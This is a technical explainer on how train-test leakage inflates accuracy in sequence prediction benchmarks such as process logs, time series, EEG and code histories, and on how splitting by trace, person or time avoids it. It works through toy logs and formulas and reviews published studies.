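# Train-test leakage in sequence prediction benchmarks: how it inflates accuracy, and how to split and test without it

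## Sequence prediction, training sets and test sets

Sequence prediction means forecasting the next event in a series from the events before it. A sequence predictor learns from a log, which is a record of many past sequences, such as the steps an office took on each loan application or the places each user of a phone app visited. To measure how well the predictor works, researchers split the log into a training set, which the predictor learns from, and a test set, whose events it has to forecast. Train-test leakage occurs when training gives the predictor information that it would not have on new cases, which usually makes its test score too high. Logs of behaviour are prone to leakage because people and organisations repeat themselves, so the test set often contains much that has happened before.

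Office work provides the clearest example of sequence prediction. Many companies handle applications, invoices and complaints through software that records each step with a case number and a time. Researchers on business processes use the term "next activity prediction" for predicting the next step in a case that is still open. *Learning from the Data to Predict the Process* (Pfeiffer, Abb and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical motive for the task, which is that a manager who sees a delay or a breach of the rules coming can act before it happens. The paper also points out that a wrong forecast may lead the manager to do something unnecessary or even harmful.

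Another kind of log records the places a person visits and when. *Trajectory Test-Train Overlap in Next-Location Prediction Datasets* (Luca, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2022) defines next-location prediction as forecasting the next place a person will visit from their current and earlier trips. The paper lists uses including travel recommendation, location-aware advertising and early warning of public emergencies. How often a location is recorded varies by dataset. Taxis in the paper's San Francisco data report their position every ten seconds on average, while users of the social network Foursquare appear only when they check in somewhere. The records must also be divided into sequences. Luca and colleagues split each user's record at long gaps, with a threshold of 72 hours, so the researcher partly decides what counts as one sequence.

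In retail data, each event in a sequence is a purchase or a basket of purchases. *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024) describes next-basket recommendation as proposing a group of items to a customer based on a time-ordered series of earlier baskets. The survey separates repeat items, which the customer has bought before, from explore items, which are new to the customer, and rates repeat items as considerably easier to predict. A likely reason is that many items in the next basket are repeat purchases made at steady intervals, a pattern Cao (2026) observes in *CASE* from work at the retailer Walmart.

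All these sequences are predictable because they follow routines. Routine also makes different parts of a log look much alike, so it is difficult to measure how well a predictor works.

### From one trace to several examples

A trace is one complete sequence in a log, and a prefix is the first part of a trace. Suppose an office registers a loan application (A), checks the applicant's income (B), checks the credit history (C) and sends a decision (D). The trace is ABCD. Cutting it after the first, second or third step gives a prefix and a question with a known answer, which is the step that comes next. The answer is B for the prefix A, C for AB and D for ABC.

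Each of these questions with its answer is an example, where the prefix is the input and the next event is the label. *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction* (Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2023) builds examples this way, turning a trace of n events into n − 1 examples. *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction* (Weytjens and Weber, 2026) gets one more example from each trace by adding an artificial "end" event, because the completion of a case is also worth predicting.

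Long traces yield many more examples than short ones. Of the public office logs that Weytjens and Weber use, BPI17 has 29,306 cases and 1,100,691 prefixes, about 38 per case. BPI20_RFP, a log of payment requests, has 5,701 cases and 30,153 prefixes, about five per case. A score averaged over examples therefore gives a long case much more weight than a short one.

The letters simplify real events, which also have a time, often the name of the employee or department, and sometimes an amount of money. A predictor may use all of this information. The same way of cutting sequences works for movements, where the label is the next place, and for shopping, where the label is a set of items and the predictor outputs a list.

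### What the test score estimates

During training, a learning procedure adjusts the predictor until its outputs fit the labeled examples in the training set. A good score on those same examples shows little about how well it predicts new ones, because it was fitted to their labels. Researchers therefore score it on a test set of examples left out of training. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this division the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Researchers can do anything they like with the training set, then rank the models by their scores on the test set.

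Testing models on held-out data became an established practice in the late 1980s. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the American defence research agency DARPA had for years funded artificial intelligence research that promised a great deal, and had no good way to measure progress. It turned to concrete prediction problems with public training data, and judged the models on data they had not seen. A present-day benchmark consists of a prediction problem, a data set with a fixed split, a measure of success and a leaderboard, which adds a public ranking.

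For next-step prediction the usual measure is accuracy, the share of test examples for which the predictor names the right next event:

accuracy = number of test examples predicted correctly ÷ number of test examples

Luca and colleagues use a more lenient version of accuracy for places, which counts an answer as right if the true place is among the predictor's top five guesses. When a few events dominate a log, a predictor that always predicts the most common event can have high accuracy but fail on every rare one. Weytjens and Weber therefore also report macro-F1, which gives each kind of event equal weight.

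The log already contains the answers to the test examples, so the score on them is useful as an estimate of how often the predictor would be right on an endless supply of new cases, which no one can observe directly. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish the empirical error, which is the average error on the test set, from the expected error, which is the average over the whole population of cases from which the test set comes. If every wrong answer counts as one error, accuracy is one minus the empirical error. They give three conditions under which the empirical error is a valid estimate of the expected error: the test data are independent of the model, the test examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and there are enough of them.

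The number of test examples needed depends on how precise the score must be. For a predictor whose true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of the score (roughly, its typical distance from the true accuracy) is 4 percentage points with 100 independent test examples and 0.4 points with 10,000. Prefixes taken from the same application in a log are not independent. For example, AB and ABC share their opening steps and their applicant, so 10,000 prefixes usually carry less information than 10,000 independent examples would.

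The requirement that test data be independent of the model deserves the most attention. A predictor is built from its training cases, so test cases that depend on those cases also depend on the predictor, and its errors on them are no longer a guide to its errors on new cases. In the extreme case, someone copies the test set into the training set. A program that only stores inputs with their answers will then get nearly everything right, but its score has no bearing on how it will do on new cases. *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a teaching page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, compares independence to a "warranty" on the test score that is void as soon as the two samples depend on each other. A researcher who picks a model's settings by looking at the test score has also used the test set for training. Luca and colleagues therefore make such choices on a separate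 validation set. They train on the first 70% of each user's trajectories, tune on the next 10% and test on the last 20%.

Independent sequences can still be identical, just as two throws of a die can both come up six. An office that treats most applications alike will produce identical traces for unrelated applicants. A test on such traces may fairly estimate how well the predictor will do on similar traces, but reveal almost nothing about how it would handle a sequence of steps it had never encountered.

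### Leakage

Kaufman and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, give a widely used definition of leakage as the introduction of information about the target (the thing to be predicted) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, takes "legitimately" to mean that the information would be available at the moment of prediction. For an open loan application, the steps so far and the applications that the office has already closed would be available, but the later steps of the same application would not.

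Leakage can enter through the inputs or the choice of cases. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) gives an example of each. In the first, a model for predicting high blood pressure had the patient's use of blood pressure drugs among its inputs, which nearly reveals the answer. In the second, a study on tissue images used different images from the same patients for training and testing, although its claim was about predicting gene mutations in new patients. Both models could exploit a connection that exists in the data set but not in the cases the claim is about. Kapoor and Narayanan do not count dependence between training and test samples as leakage if the claim concerns cases with the same dependence. This exception matters for logs full of routine.

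The two researchers keep a list of papers affected by leakage, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. As of its latest update, in May 2024, it included 648 papers from 30 fields. In AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they say they suspect this is a vast underestimate, because in many fields a systematic search finds leakage in most of the studies sampled.

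How much leakage adds to a score depends on the model as well as the data. Sharma copied a random fifth of the test cases, answers included, into the training sets of eight small data sets and compared each model with the same model on the clean split. Leakage raised the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by 1.52 percentage points on average. Random forests, which can fit a small region around a single case, gained 2.55 points. Logistic regression, which has to separate the cases with one straight boundary, gained 0.65. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern in experiments on a collection of 2,047 data sets. With 10% duplication, the standardised effect was about three times as large for decision trees as for naive Bayes, which has little room to store individual cases.

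There are reasons not to assume that gains in sequence prediction would be as modest as these. Some of Sharma's data sets were so easy that the clean score was already close to the maximum and had little room to rise. Both experiments used tables of separate rows and kept duplication within limits the researcher had chosen. Real logs have no such limits, and in the office logs that Abb and colleagues examined, more than 80% of test prefixes also occurred in training.

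### A toy log

An invented log that uses the four steps of the loan application illustrates the problem and is small enough to check by hand. In the training set, the office handled five applications in the usual order, skipped the credit check in two others, and reversed the order of the two checks in another. The test set contains one application handled in the usual order and one in which the office skipped the income check.

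| Part of the log | Trace | Number of times |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | ABCD | 5 |
| Training set | ABD | 2 |
| Training set | ACBD | 1 |
| Test set | ABCD | 1 |
| Test set | ACD | 1 |

The two test traces give five test examples:

| Test trace | Input (prefix) | Label (next event) |
|---|---|---|
| ABCD | A | B |
| ABCD | AB | C |
| ABCD | ABC | D |
| ACD | A | C |
| ACD | AC | D |

A predictor's accuracy on these five questions does not show how it used the eight training traces to answer them. It may have learned a regularity of the office, such as that the decision comes after the checks, which would still help with an application that took an unfamiliar route. Or it may have stored each prefix from the training traces with the step that followed, and looked the answer up. Pfeiffer and colleagues want a model that has learned the process rather than "merely a good representation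 of the training data".

Weytjens and Weber compared large language models of up to four billion parameters with a predictor that only counts which step most often followed the current one. On most of their seven office logs, the counting predictor matched the language models or came close. Accuracy alone does not show whether the language models learned little beyond those counts or learned more but had no opportunity to use it in the test.

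## Why random splits of logged sequences leak

Items in a log are usually related. They may be copies of each other, share an opening, overlap in time or come from the same person. A random split, the simplest way to divide a data set, works well for unrelated items, but here it puts related items in both the training and test sets. How much this adds to a score depends largely on what the researcher shuffles, which may be whole traces, prefixes, short windows of a recording or single lines of code.

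### Routine repeats whole traces

In the toy log, five of the eight training traces are ABCD, and so is one of the two test traces. Nobody made a mistake in splitting it. If a route accounts for a share p of all cases, and the training set holds n independent cases, then

chance that the route occurs in training = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one application in a hundred takes a certain route, a training set of 1,000 cases has a 99.996% chance of containing a copy of that route. For a route that only one application in a thousand takes, the chance is still 63%. Collecting more data increases this overlap between the training and test sets.

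Splitting by date would not remove the copies either, because the office keeps the same routine after that date. The copies are a problem only if someone takes the score as evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar routes.

### Different traces share an opening

The other test trace in the toy log, ACD, does not occur in training. Cutting it gives the prefixes A and AC. All eight training traces begin with A, and the training trace ACBD begins with AC, so both prefixes are also training inputs. In total, all five test inputs in the toy log also occur in training.

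Short prefixes are the most likely to appear in both the training and test sets because there are so few of them. An office with ten kinds of step can produce at most ten different one-step prefixes and a hundred two-step prefixes. A repeated prefix does not guarantee a correct prediction, because the next step can differ. After AC, the training case went on to B and the test case to D.

This overlap arises even when the researcher keeps every trace whole, but shuffling the prefixes makes it worse. Suppose the researcher cuts ABCD into its three examples and randomly assigns each to the training or test set. The prefix AB, with the answer C, may land in the test set while ABC, with the answer D, lands in the training set. The training input ABC then contains the test answer, C.

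With bare letters this hardly matters, because so many applications run ABCD anyway. Real events also have times and often amounts, which make a case recognisable. If only one application was for 12,450 euros and arrived at 9:14 on a Tuesday, a predictor that has stored a longer prefix of it can look up the next step. With 80% of the examples in training, if a test prefix has k longer prefixes from the same trace, the probability that at least one of them is in training is 1 − 0.2ᵏ, which is 80% for one longer prefix, 96% for two and 99.2% for three. In a log like BPI17, with about 38 prefixes per case, the next step for almost every test prefix would appear in the training inputs. Assigning each whole trace to either training or test prevents this completely, without discarding any data.

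### Neighbouring windows share most of their points

Temperatures, prices and network traffic are recorded as long series that don't divide naturally into cases, so researchers cut them into windows of fixed length. For example, one window might have ten days of temperatures as its input and the eleventh day as its label, with the next window starting a day later. The two inputs share nine of their ten values, and the label of the earlier window is an input of the later one. If a random split puts 80% of the windows in the training set, a test window has at least one of its two immediate neighbours there 96% of the time.

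Neighbouring points can leak even without windows. *Sequence Interpolation Overfitting* (Dramko, 2025) gives the example of four years of daily closing prices for a stock. If the researcher shuffles the days, most test days lie between two training days, and the price on a given day is usually close to the average of the prices on either side. Suppose the price moves each day by an independent random step of the same typical size. A forecast that repeats the previous day's price is off by one full step. The midpoint between the two neighbouring days' prices is off by half the difference between two steps, which is typically about 71% as large. A model could cut its error by about 29% this way without learning anything about what moves the price. It would lose this advantage in real use, where the price for the day after the forecast is not yet known.

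Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect of overlapping windows on 1,462 daily temperatures from 2013 to 2017. They trained a small LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory along the sequence, in two ways. In the leaky version they cut the windows first and split them afterwards. In the clean version they split the series first and cut windows within each part, so that no window crossed a boundary. They then calculated by what percentage leakage made the error look smaller:

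understatement = (clean error − leaky error) ÷ clean error × 100

How much leakage understated the error depended on the type of test. In ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other nine, leakage understated the error by 3.7% for forecasts one step ahead and by 20.5% for forecasts three steps ahead. With a single split into an earlier 80% and a later 20%, the understatement never exceeded 2.6%. This is probably because a single split has only one boundary, and only the few windows next to it overlap with the other side. Most of the ten parts have a boundary at each end and are also shorter, so overlapping windows make up a larger share of the test.

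These parts were consecutive blocks of days, whereas shuffling exposes nearly every window to leakage. When the windows were cut before the split and the LSTM was trained for 50 rounds, its error was 1.63 degrees under a random 80/20 split and 1.78 under a split in time order. The two tests covered different days, so leakage may not explain the whole gap. The study used one series and one small network, and some of its figures are uncertain. For predictions two steps ahead, the leaky runs understated the error by 19.3%, but the clean runs in that comparison had an average error of 2.09 with a standard deviation of 0.47.

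Overlapping windows do not always inflate a score. CIC-IDS2017, a popular benchmark for detecting attacks on computer networks, contains about 2.8 million flows from five days of traffic. Each flow summarizes one exchange between two machines. Studies often report accuracy near 99% on this benchmark, and many split it at random. Moczkodan and Ragab (2026), in *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?*, point out that about 80% of the flows are harmless, so a program that never raised an alarm would be about 80% accurate. They judged models by macro-F1 instead.

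The task was to classify the last flow in a window of 20. The researchers grouped flows with the same two addresses, the same ports and the same protocol into conversations, and cut the windows within each conversation. They compared nine models under a random split of windows and under a split that kept each conversation entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, scored 0.78 under the random split and 0.55 under the conversation split, which looks like a clear case of leakage.

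It was not, because the researchers had also changed how they filled short windows. About 73% of the windows came from conversations with fewer than 20 flows. For the random split they filled the empty places by repeating the last flow, as earlier studies had done. For the split by conversation they used zeros and had the model ignore them. To separate the two changes, they also ran the random split with zeros:

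| Model | Random split, last flow repeated | Random split, zeros | Split by conversation, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Convolutional network | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Transformer | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The Transformer's score fell when the repeated flows disappeared, but changing the split did not lower it. A random forest, which used only the last flow, scored 0.77 under the random split and 0.78 under the split by conversation. The split probably mattered so little because the conversations were short. A conversation of fewer than 20 flows fills just one window, so nearly three-quarters of the windows had no overlapping neighbour that could cause leakage.

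One loss was much larger than the averages suggest. For "Bot" traffic, which comes from hijacked machines, the LSTM, the GRU and the convolutional network detected 80% of the windows under the random split and 22% under the split by conversation. However, these conversations rarely fill a window, so the change of filling may partly explain this drop too. Moczkodan and Ragab also tried a split by time, but it was useless on this data set because different types of attack were scheduled for different days. Only two of the 13 kinds of traffic occurred in the last fifth of the recording.

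### Items of common origin share their fate

Windows with no points in common can still leak if they come from the same source. An electroencephalogram (EEG), for example, records the brain's electrical activity. A five-minute recording from one patient gives 150 two-second windows, all labelled with that patient's diagnosis. If a researcher shuffles the windows and holds out a tenth, about 135 of the patient's windows go into training. A model that has learned to recognise the patient will classify the other 15 correctly, even if it has learned nothing about the disease.

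Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, tested this on 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 49 who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. They used a neural network design from an earlier study without changing it. When they split the segments at random, its accuracy was 99.8%. Keeping all of each person's segments on one side of the split reduced accuracy to 53.0% (95% confidence interval 43.1% to 64.8%), compared with 50% for guessing.

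Brookshire and colleagues repeated the comparison for epileptic seizures, using recordings from 14 patients. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1%, a smaller drop than for Alzheimer's. Every patient had segments with and without a seizure, so recognising the patient was not enough to predict the label. Leakage from a shared source is therefore likely to be largest when all items from that source have the same label. Random splitting was also normal practice. Of 63 published studies that used deep learning on EEG to identify disorders, they found only 17 that clearly kept each person's data on one side of the split.

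Leaving a gap between training and test segments does not solve the problem. *The more, the better?* (2024) describes a split that tested on a run of consecutive segments from each recording and kept the segments next to that run out of training. The predictions were still almost perfect most of the time. A gap can help against things that change over minutes, such as the slow drifts and changes in electrode contact that *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) lists as shared by neighbouring trials, but not against a person's traits, which stay the same throughout the recording.

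The leak can also mislead researchers while they are still developing a model. In experiments on six data sets, *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) reports very high accuracy on validation samples chosen at random from the training subjects, but only chance-level accuracy on new subjects. A researcher watching the validation score would have had no warning that the model would fail on new subjects. When the validation set consisted of separate subjects, the score was at chance level from the start.

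Some results remain good under a stricter split. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG Using Asymmetry-Aware Spectral Features* reports 93.5% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) with each participant's data in either the training set or the test set, never both. Grouping the data by participant took some care because the data set reused subject numbers in different diagnostic folders. Training and testing on the same person is also right for some uses. After comparing over 100,000 trained models, Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, recommend splitting by person but say that analysis within one person can be acceptable in cases such as brain-computer interfaces.

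In software, common origin is harder to notice. Suppose a programmer adds a feature in one commit (a batch of changes saved together) that puts new lines into three files. A year later, the team drops the feature and deletes all those lines. If a researcher splits the data by file to test predictions of how long each line survives, two of the files may go into training and one into the test. The test file and its lines are different from those in training, but a model that recognises the commit by its author and size has already learned that its lines were deleted after a year.

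Gurov (2026) ran into this problem in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, which followed 32.5 million lines of code in 120 TypeScript projects. His first classifier predicted whether a line would be deleted within ninety days, and he split the lines into training and test sets by file. It reached an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of 0.92. This means that when a line deleted within ninety days was paired with one that was not, the classifier rated the deleted line as riskier 92% of the time. Gurov did not believe the result because nothing in his other models could explain such accurate predictions.

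To find the cause, he took lines from one half-year and changed only how he split them. He measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of lines in which the shorter-lived line had the higher predicted risk. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Unlike the AUC, concordance does not depend on a cut-off such as ninety days, so the figures below are not directly comparable with the AUC of 0.92. These figures are for removal, meaning the deletion of a line together with its file or in a large edit.

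| What stays on one side of the split | Concordance for removal |
|---|---|
| All lines in a file | 0.83 |
| All lines that disappear in the same deletion | 0.77 |
| All lines from a commit, or all lines in a directory | about 0.75 |
| Training on the past, test on the following half-year | 0.72 |

Each of the model's inputs described a line or its surroundings when the line was written, so none came from the future. The leak came from outcomes shared between the training and test sets. An earlier draft of the paper attributed it to lines being deleted together, but keeping those lines on the same side of the split lowered concordance only to 0.77. Gurov now considers it more important that lines were added in the same commit. The two explanations are hard to separate because two-thirds of the lines that are added in one commit and later deleted are also deleted in one commit.

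Of the total drop of 0.11, the 0.08 between the file split and the commit split is the clearest evidence of common origin, because both splits use lines from the same half-year. The other 0.03 may partly reflect real change in how projects remove code. Even a concordance of 0.72 overstates the model's performance, because it was the best result from five test periods, and the worst was 0.55. For small local edits, which tend to concern individual lines, concordance fell by only about 0.06 between the file split and the test on later lines.

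### Training data from after the test moment

Suppose the loan office abolishes the credit check on 1 July. A researcher takes the log for the whole year and puts a random 80% of the applications into training. One of the test cases is an application from 2 July. By then the office had handled almost no applications under the new rule, but the training set contains months of them, so the predictor handles this case easily. Although the applicants are all different and no trace is in both sets, the score is too high, because a predictor used on 2 July could not have been trained on later applications.

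The same thing happens in recommendation, when a system learns from purchases made after the one it has to predict. Dramko advises the usual remedy for neighbouring points, which is to take one continuous block of days as the test set. This removes nearly all the close neighbours, but unless the block comes at the end of the series, the training set still includes everything that happened after it, such as a crash or a new price level.

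Future information might also leak through a different series. Some recent forecasting models train on large collections of series from many fields and are then tested on others. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of Melbourne weather data, which run from January 2010 to May 2021, and pedestrian counts from the same city, whose test period is at the end of April 2020. Several models have both in their data. If rain keeps people at home, weather data from the test period could help a model predict the pedestrian counts. The paper presents this as a theoretical possibility and doesn't estimate how much it might raise a score.

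### When a random split is valid

Shuffling data that have an order in time is sometimes valid. An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a series from a fixed number of previous values. *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) showed that standard cross-validation is valid for models that use only those values and whose errors are uncorrelated. In the paper's simulations and a real example, it even did better than testing on the end of the series. One advantage is that every observation is used for testing.

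The simplest such series shows why this can work. Let each day's value be a fixed fraction of the previous day's value plus a random shock:

yₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The examples are the pairs (y₁, y₂), (y₂, y₃) and so on, so neighbours overlap just as windows do. But once the model accounts for the previous value, only the shock is left to predict, and the shocks on other days carry no information about it. A model with a single coefficient also can't memorise individual days. If the model is too simple, for example because it omits a weekly rhythm, its errors will be correlated, and the errors on training days will carry information about the days between them. *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, software documentation by Caceres and Hyndman, therefore includes the Ljung–Box test, which checks for correlation between errors at different times. If the test detects any,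 the cross-validated error may be too low and researchers should not use it.

A small bias can remain even when the errors pass this check, as Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, showed. Write the value to be predicted as y = μ + ε, where μ is the best possible forecast and ε is the shock. Let m be the forecast of a model fitted without this observation. Its squared error is

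(y − m)² = ε² + 2(μ − m)ε + (μ − m)²

On average, ε² is noise that no model can avoid, and (μ − m)² is how far the model is from the best forecast, which is what the researcher wants to know. Cross-validation is fair if the middle term averages to zero, as it does with independent data. In a time series, y is also the input of the next day's example, which is still in the training set, so the shock has already influenced the fitted coefficient and, through it, the forecast m. The resulting bias fades as the series grows, because each shock then matters less to the coefficient. It is zero for the last observation, since no later example contains that shock. This is a theoretical reason to test on the end of a series even where shuffling does little harm.

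If the next step in an office's log depended only on the current step and on chance, a random split would give a nearly fair estimate of how well a table of step frequencies would predict that office's future cases. This would hold even though almost every test input would have a copy in training.

Most logs are further from this ideal than a temperature series. Predictors often receive times, amounts or user numbers along with the previous events, and these extra inputs can identify a case or a person. Errors are usually correlated, because a slow clerk, an unusual applicant or an abandoned software feature affects many examples. A network with hundreds of thousands of parameters can also store individual cases, so there is no reason to expect the bias to fade as quickly as it does for one coefficient.

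Behaviour also changes over time. *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models* compared ways of estimating a model's error on 174 real series. Cross-validation with continuous blocks suited stationary series, whose statistical pattern stays the same. When the pattern changed, testing on later data gave more accurate estimates.

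## Deciding what the test score should stand for

A test score can estimate a predictor's accuracy on all the cases that will arrive in future, including repeats of training cases, or only on cases that do not occur in the training set. A loan office deciding whether to buy the software may care mostly about accuracy on all future cases. If it expects applications to start taking new routes, it also needs to know the accuracy on unseen cases. Overlap between the training and test sets can therefore be appropriate for estimating accuracy on all future cases, but not for estimating accuracy on unseen ones.

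Learning theory has separate terms for the two quantities. In *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, Roos, Grünwald and colleagues use "standard generalization error" for the expected error on all new cases, including those whose input occurred in training. The off-training-set error is the expected error on only the new cases whose input did not occur in training. They point out that dictionaries often explain "generalization" in terms of unseen instances.

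### How the seen share affects the score

Call a test example seen if its input also occurs in the training set and unseen if it does not, and let s be the seen share of the test set. Then

accuracy = s × (accuracy on seen) + (1 − s) × (accuracy on unseen)

Suppose that model A is slightly better at repeats and model B is much better at unseen cases:

| Model | Accuracy on seen | Accuracy on unseen | Score at s = 0.9 | Score at s = 0.5 |
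|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.806 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.802 | 0.73 |

The ranking of the same two models depends on s, the share of test cases that are seen. At s = 0.9, model A scores 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.806 and narrowly beats model B. At s = 0.5, B leads by six points. A is ahead by 0.02 on seen cases and B by 0.14 on unseen cases, so they tie when 0.02s = 0.14(1 − s), which gives s = 0.875.

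A benchmark with a high seen share can hardly show progress on unseen cases because they count for so little of the score. At s = 0.9, raising accuracy on unseen cases from 0.50 to 0.64 adds only 1.4 percentage points to the score. That gain is about equal to the score's standard error on 1,000 independent test examples, and a loss of 1.6 points on seen cases would cancel it. At s = 0.98, the same improvement adds 0.28 points. A researcher who keeps whichever version of a model scores highest will therefore mostly select for better handling of repeats.

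The formula also limits how far the accuracy on unseen cases can be from the overall accuracy. The difference between them is s times the difference between the seen and unseen accuracies, so it can't exceed s. Roos and colleagues combined this limit with an upper bound on s for future cases, which they calculated by counting repeated inputs in the training set. For an abalone data set with 4,177 cases and no repeats, they found with 95% confidence that the two accuracies differ by at most 3.8 percentage points for any predictor. The bound was 65 points for 20,000 images of letters with 1,332 repeats, and 100 points, which rules out nothing, for 699 breast cancer cases with 236 repeats. So it makes little difference which accuracy a score estimates in tables with almost no repeats, but it can make a large difference in logs of routine behaviour. In the toy log, where s = 1, the test contains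 no information about accuracy on unseen inputs.

### The defence of overlap

There is a reasonable argument for leaving the repeats in if the test is meant to estimate how well a predictor will do in use. If the cases it meets in use will largely repeat earlier ones, and the test set repeats the training set to about the same degree, removing the repeats would make the test less representative of actual use.

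Abb and colleagues, who criticise the tests used for next-activity prediction, themselves ask whether the ability to generalise is "actually required" if the training and test sets contain such similar sequences of steps. *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error* (2019) defends overlap on theoretical grounds. It discusses Wolpert's theorem that a small error on the training set does not guarantee a small error outside it without assumptions about the function to be learned. The note shows that the theorem applies only where the training and test distributions do not overlap, and argues that this situation has little relevance to machine learning.

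The claim that future cases will repeat earlier ones is safe only while the repeat rate stays the same. If the loan office adds a new check at the start of each application, most prefixes will be unfamiliar the next day. The rate also varies between offices. A new branch with 200 stored applications will see more unfamiliar cases than a head office with 200,000, so B might be the better model for the branch and A for the head office. Readers need the two separate accuracies, not just the combined score, to put their own s into the formula. The result is still approximate, because unseen cases after a rule change may be harder than those in the old log.

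It is also questionable whether a benchmark should estimate performance in use. An office testing software on its own log should aim for that, but most readers of a benchmark want to know which method is better and will apply it to other data. The seen share of a public log describes one office over a few months, so there is no reason for it to decide how methods rank in general.

Repeats in the test set may also come from how someone built or split it. *SPRINT*, a paper on predicting which pairs of human proteins interact, describes an example. Park and Marcotte found that all methods did much better on test pairs when both proteins also occurred in training. In nearly all the earlier data sets they examined, almost every test pair was of this kind. In a large database of human protein interactions, only 19.2% of pairs were. For 49.2% only one protein occurred in training, and for 31.6%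 neither did. High scores on the earlier tests were therefore poor evidence of how well the methods would do on human proteins as a whole.

The repeats in the office logs do seem to come from the offices themselves. Abb and colleagues found more than 80% overlap both with random splits and when they tested on the most recent fifth of the traces. This supports the argument that overlap is acceptable when an office wants to forecast its own near future.

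That figure counts two prefixes as the same if they have the same steps in the same order, whatever the times, amounts and employees. Under a stricter rule, many more would count as unseen. Unseen cases also differ in difficulty. Abb and colleagues distinguish known steps in a new order, known values in a new combination, and values that the log does not contain. In one of their invented logs, cases worth 2 or 499 euros go on to step C and a case worth 501 euros goes to step D. A case worth 200 euros is new, but a good model should still predict C. If a step never occurred in the log, the log contains no evidence about what follows it, and they suggest that the model could output that the next step is unknown. Accuracy on unseen cases therefore averages over very different problems, and its meaning depends on which ones the test contains.

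### Why memorising rare cases can help

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that memorisation can be necessary for the best possible accuracy on new data, whereas critics of overlap usually treat it as a way to get a good score without learning. He starts from the claim that many data sets have a long tail of rare kinds of case that together make up a large part of the data. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species seen from many angles. A training set will contain just one example of some of these kinds. If the other examples do not reveal its label, a model must memorise that label to get similar cases right.

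Some of these single examples belong to kinds that are common enough to turn up again, with a frequency of around one in n, where n is the size of the training set. Others are freak cases that will probably never recur. One example isn't enough to tell them apart, so a learner that wants the useful ones has to memorise the useless ones as well. Feldman calculates the cost of not doing so:

extra error ≥ τ₁ × (expected number of one-time training examples the model gets wrong)

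Here τ₁ is the average frequency of an item, given that it occurred exactly once in training:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] ÷ E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the unknown frequency of an item, and E is the average over the possible frequencies. Feldman works this out for 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 possible items, where the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i (a Zipf distribution). About 17% of the training examples occur only once, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n, so the items that occurred once make up about 8% of new cases. With ten equally common labels, a model that has not memorised these items guesses their labels correctly a tenth of the time, so it loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

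In the simplest version of this model, where labels contain no errors, the best learner is a lookup table with a fallback. It returns the stored label for every item in the training set and the most probable label for every other item. A lookup table that does well on a benchmark may therefore be a good solution to the problem.

However, Feldman's argument concerns accuracy on future traffic. His proof splits the error between items seen in training and unseen items, as the formula for the seen share does. Memorising an item's label reduces only the error on seen items. In the Zipf example, about 17% of new cases involve unseen items. If the best learner can only guess at those, they account for all of its error, about 15%. Its accuracy is then about 85% overall and 10% on unseen items.

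In the more general version of the theory, a stored example also helps with other members of its group, including new test inputs. Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for this effect in image data in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% portions of each training set and measured how much including each training image raised the chance of classifying each test image correctly. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image strongly helped with a test image of the same class. Removing the training images in these pairs reduced test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

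The strongest effects came from near-identical images or images from the same series of photos. Feldman and Zhang call these artefacts of how the data were collected. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), one reviewer objected that the theory may seem to work only because a random split had put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. In that case, part of the benefit of memorisation would come from leakage. The objection doesn't cover all the effects, because more than 80% were weaker and mostly involved similar-looking images from different series. But the near-duplicates had the largest effects, so they probably account for a disproportionate share of the 2.5 points.

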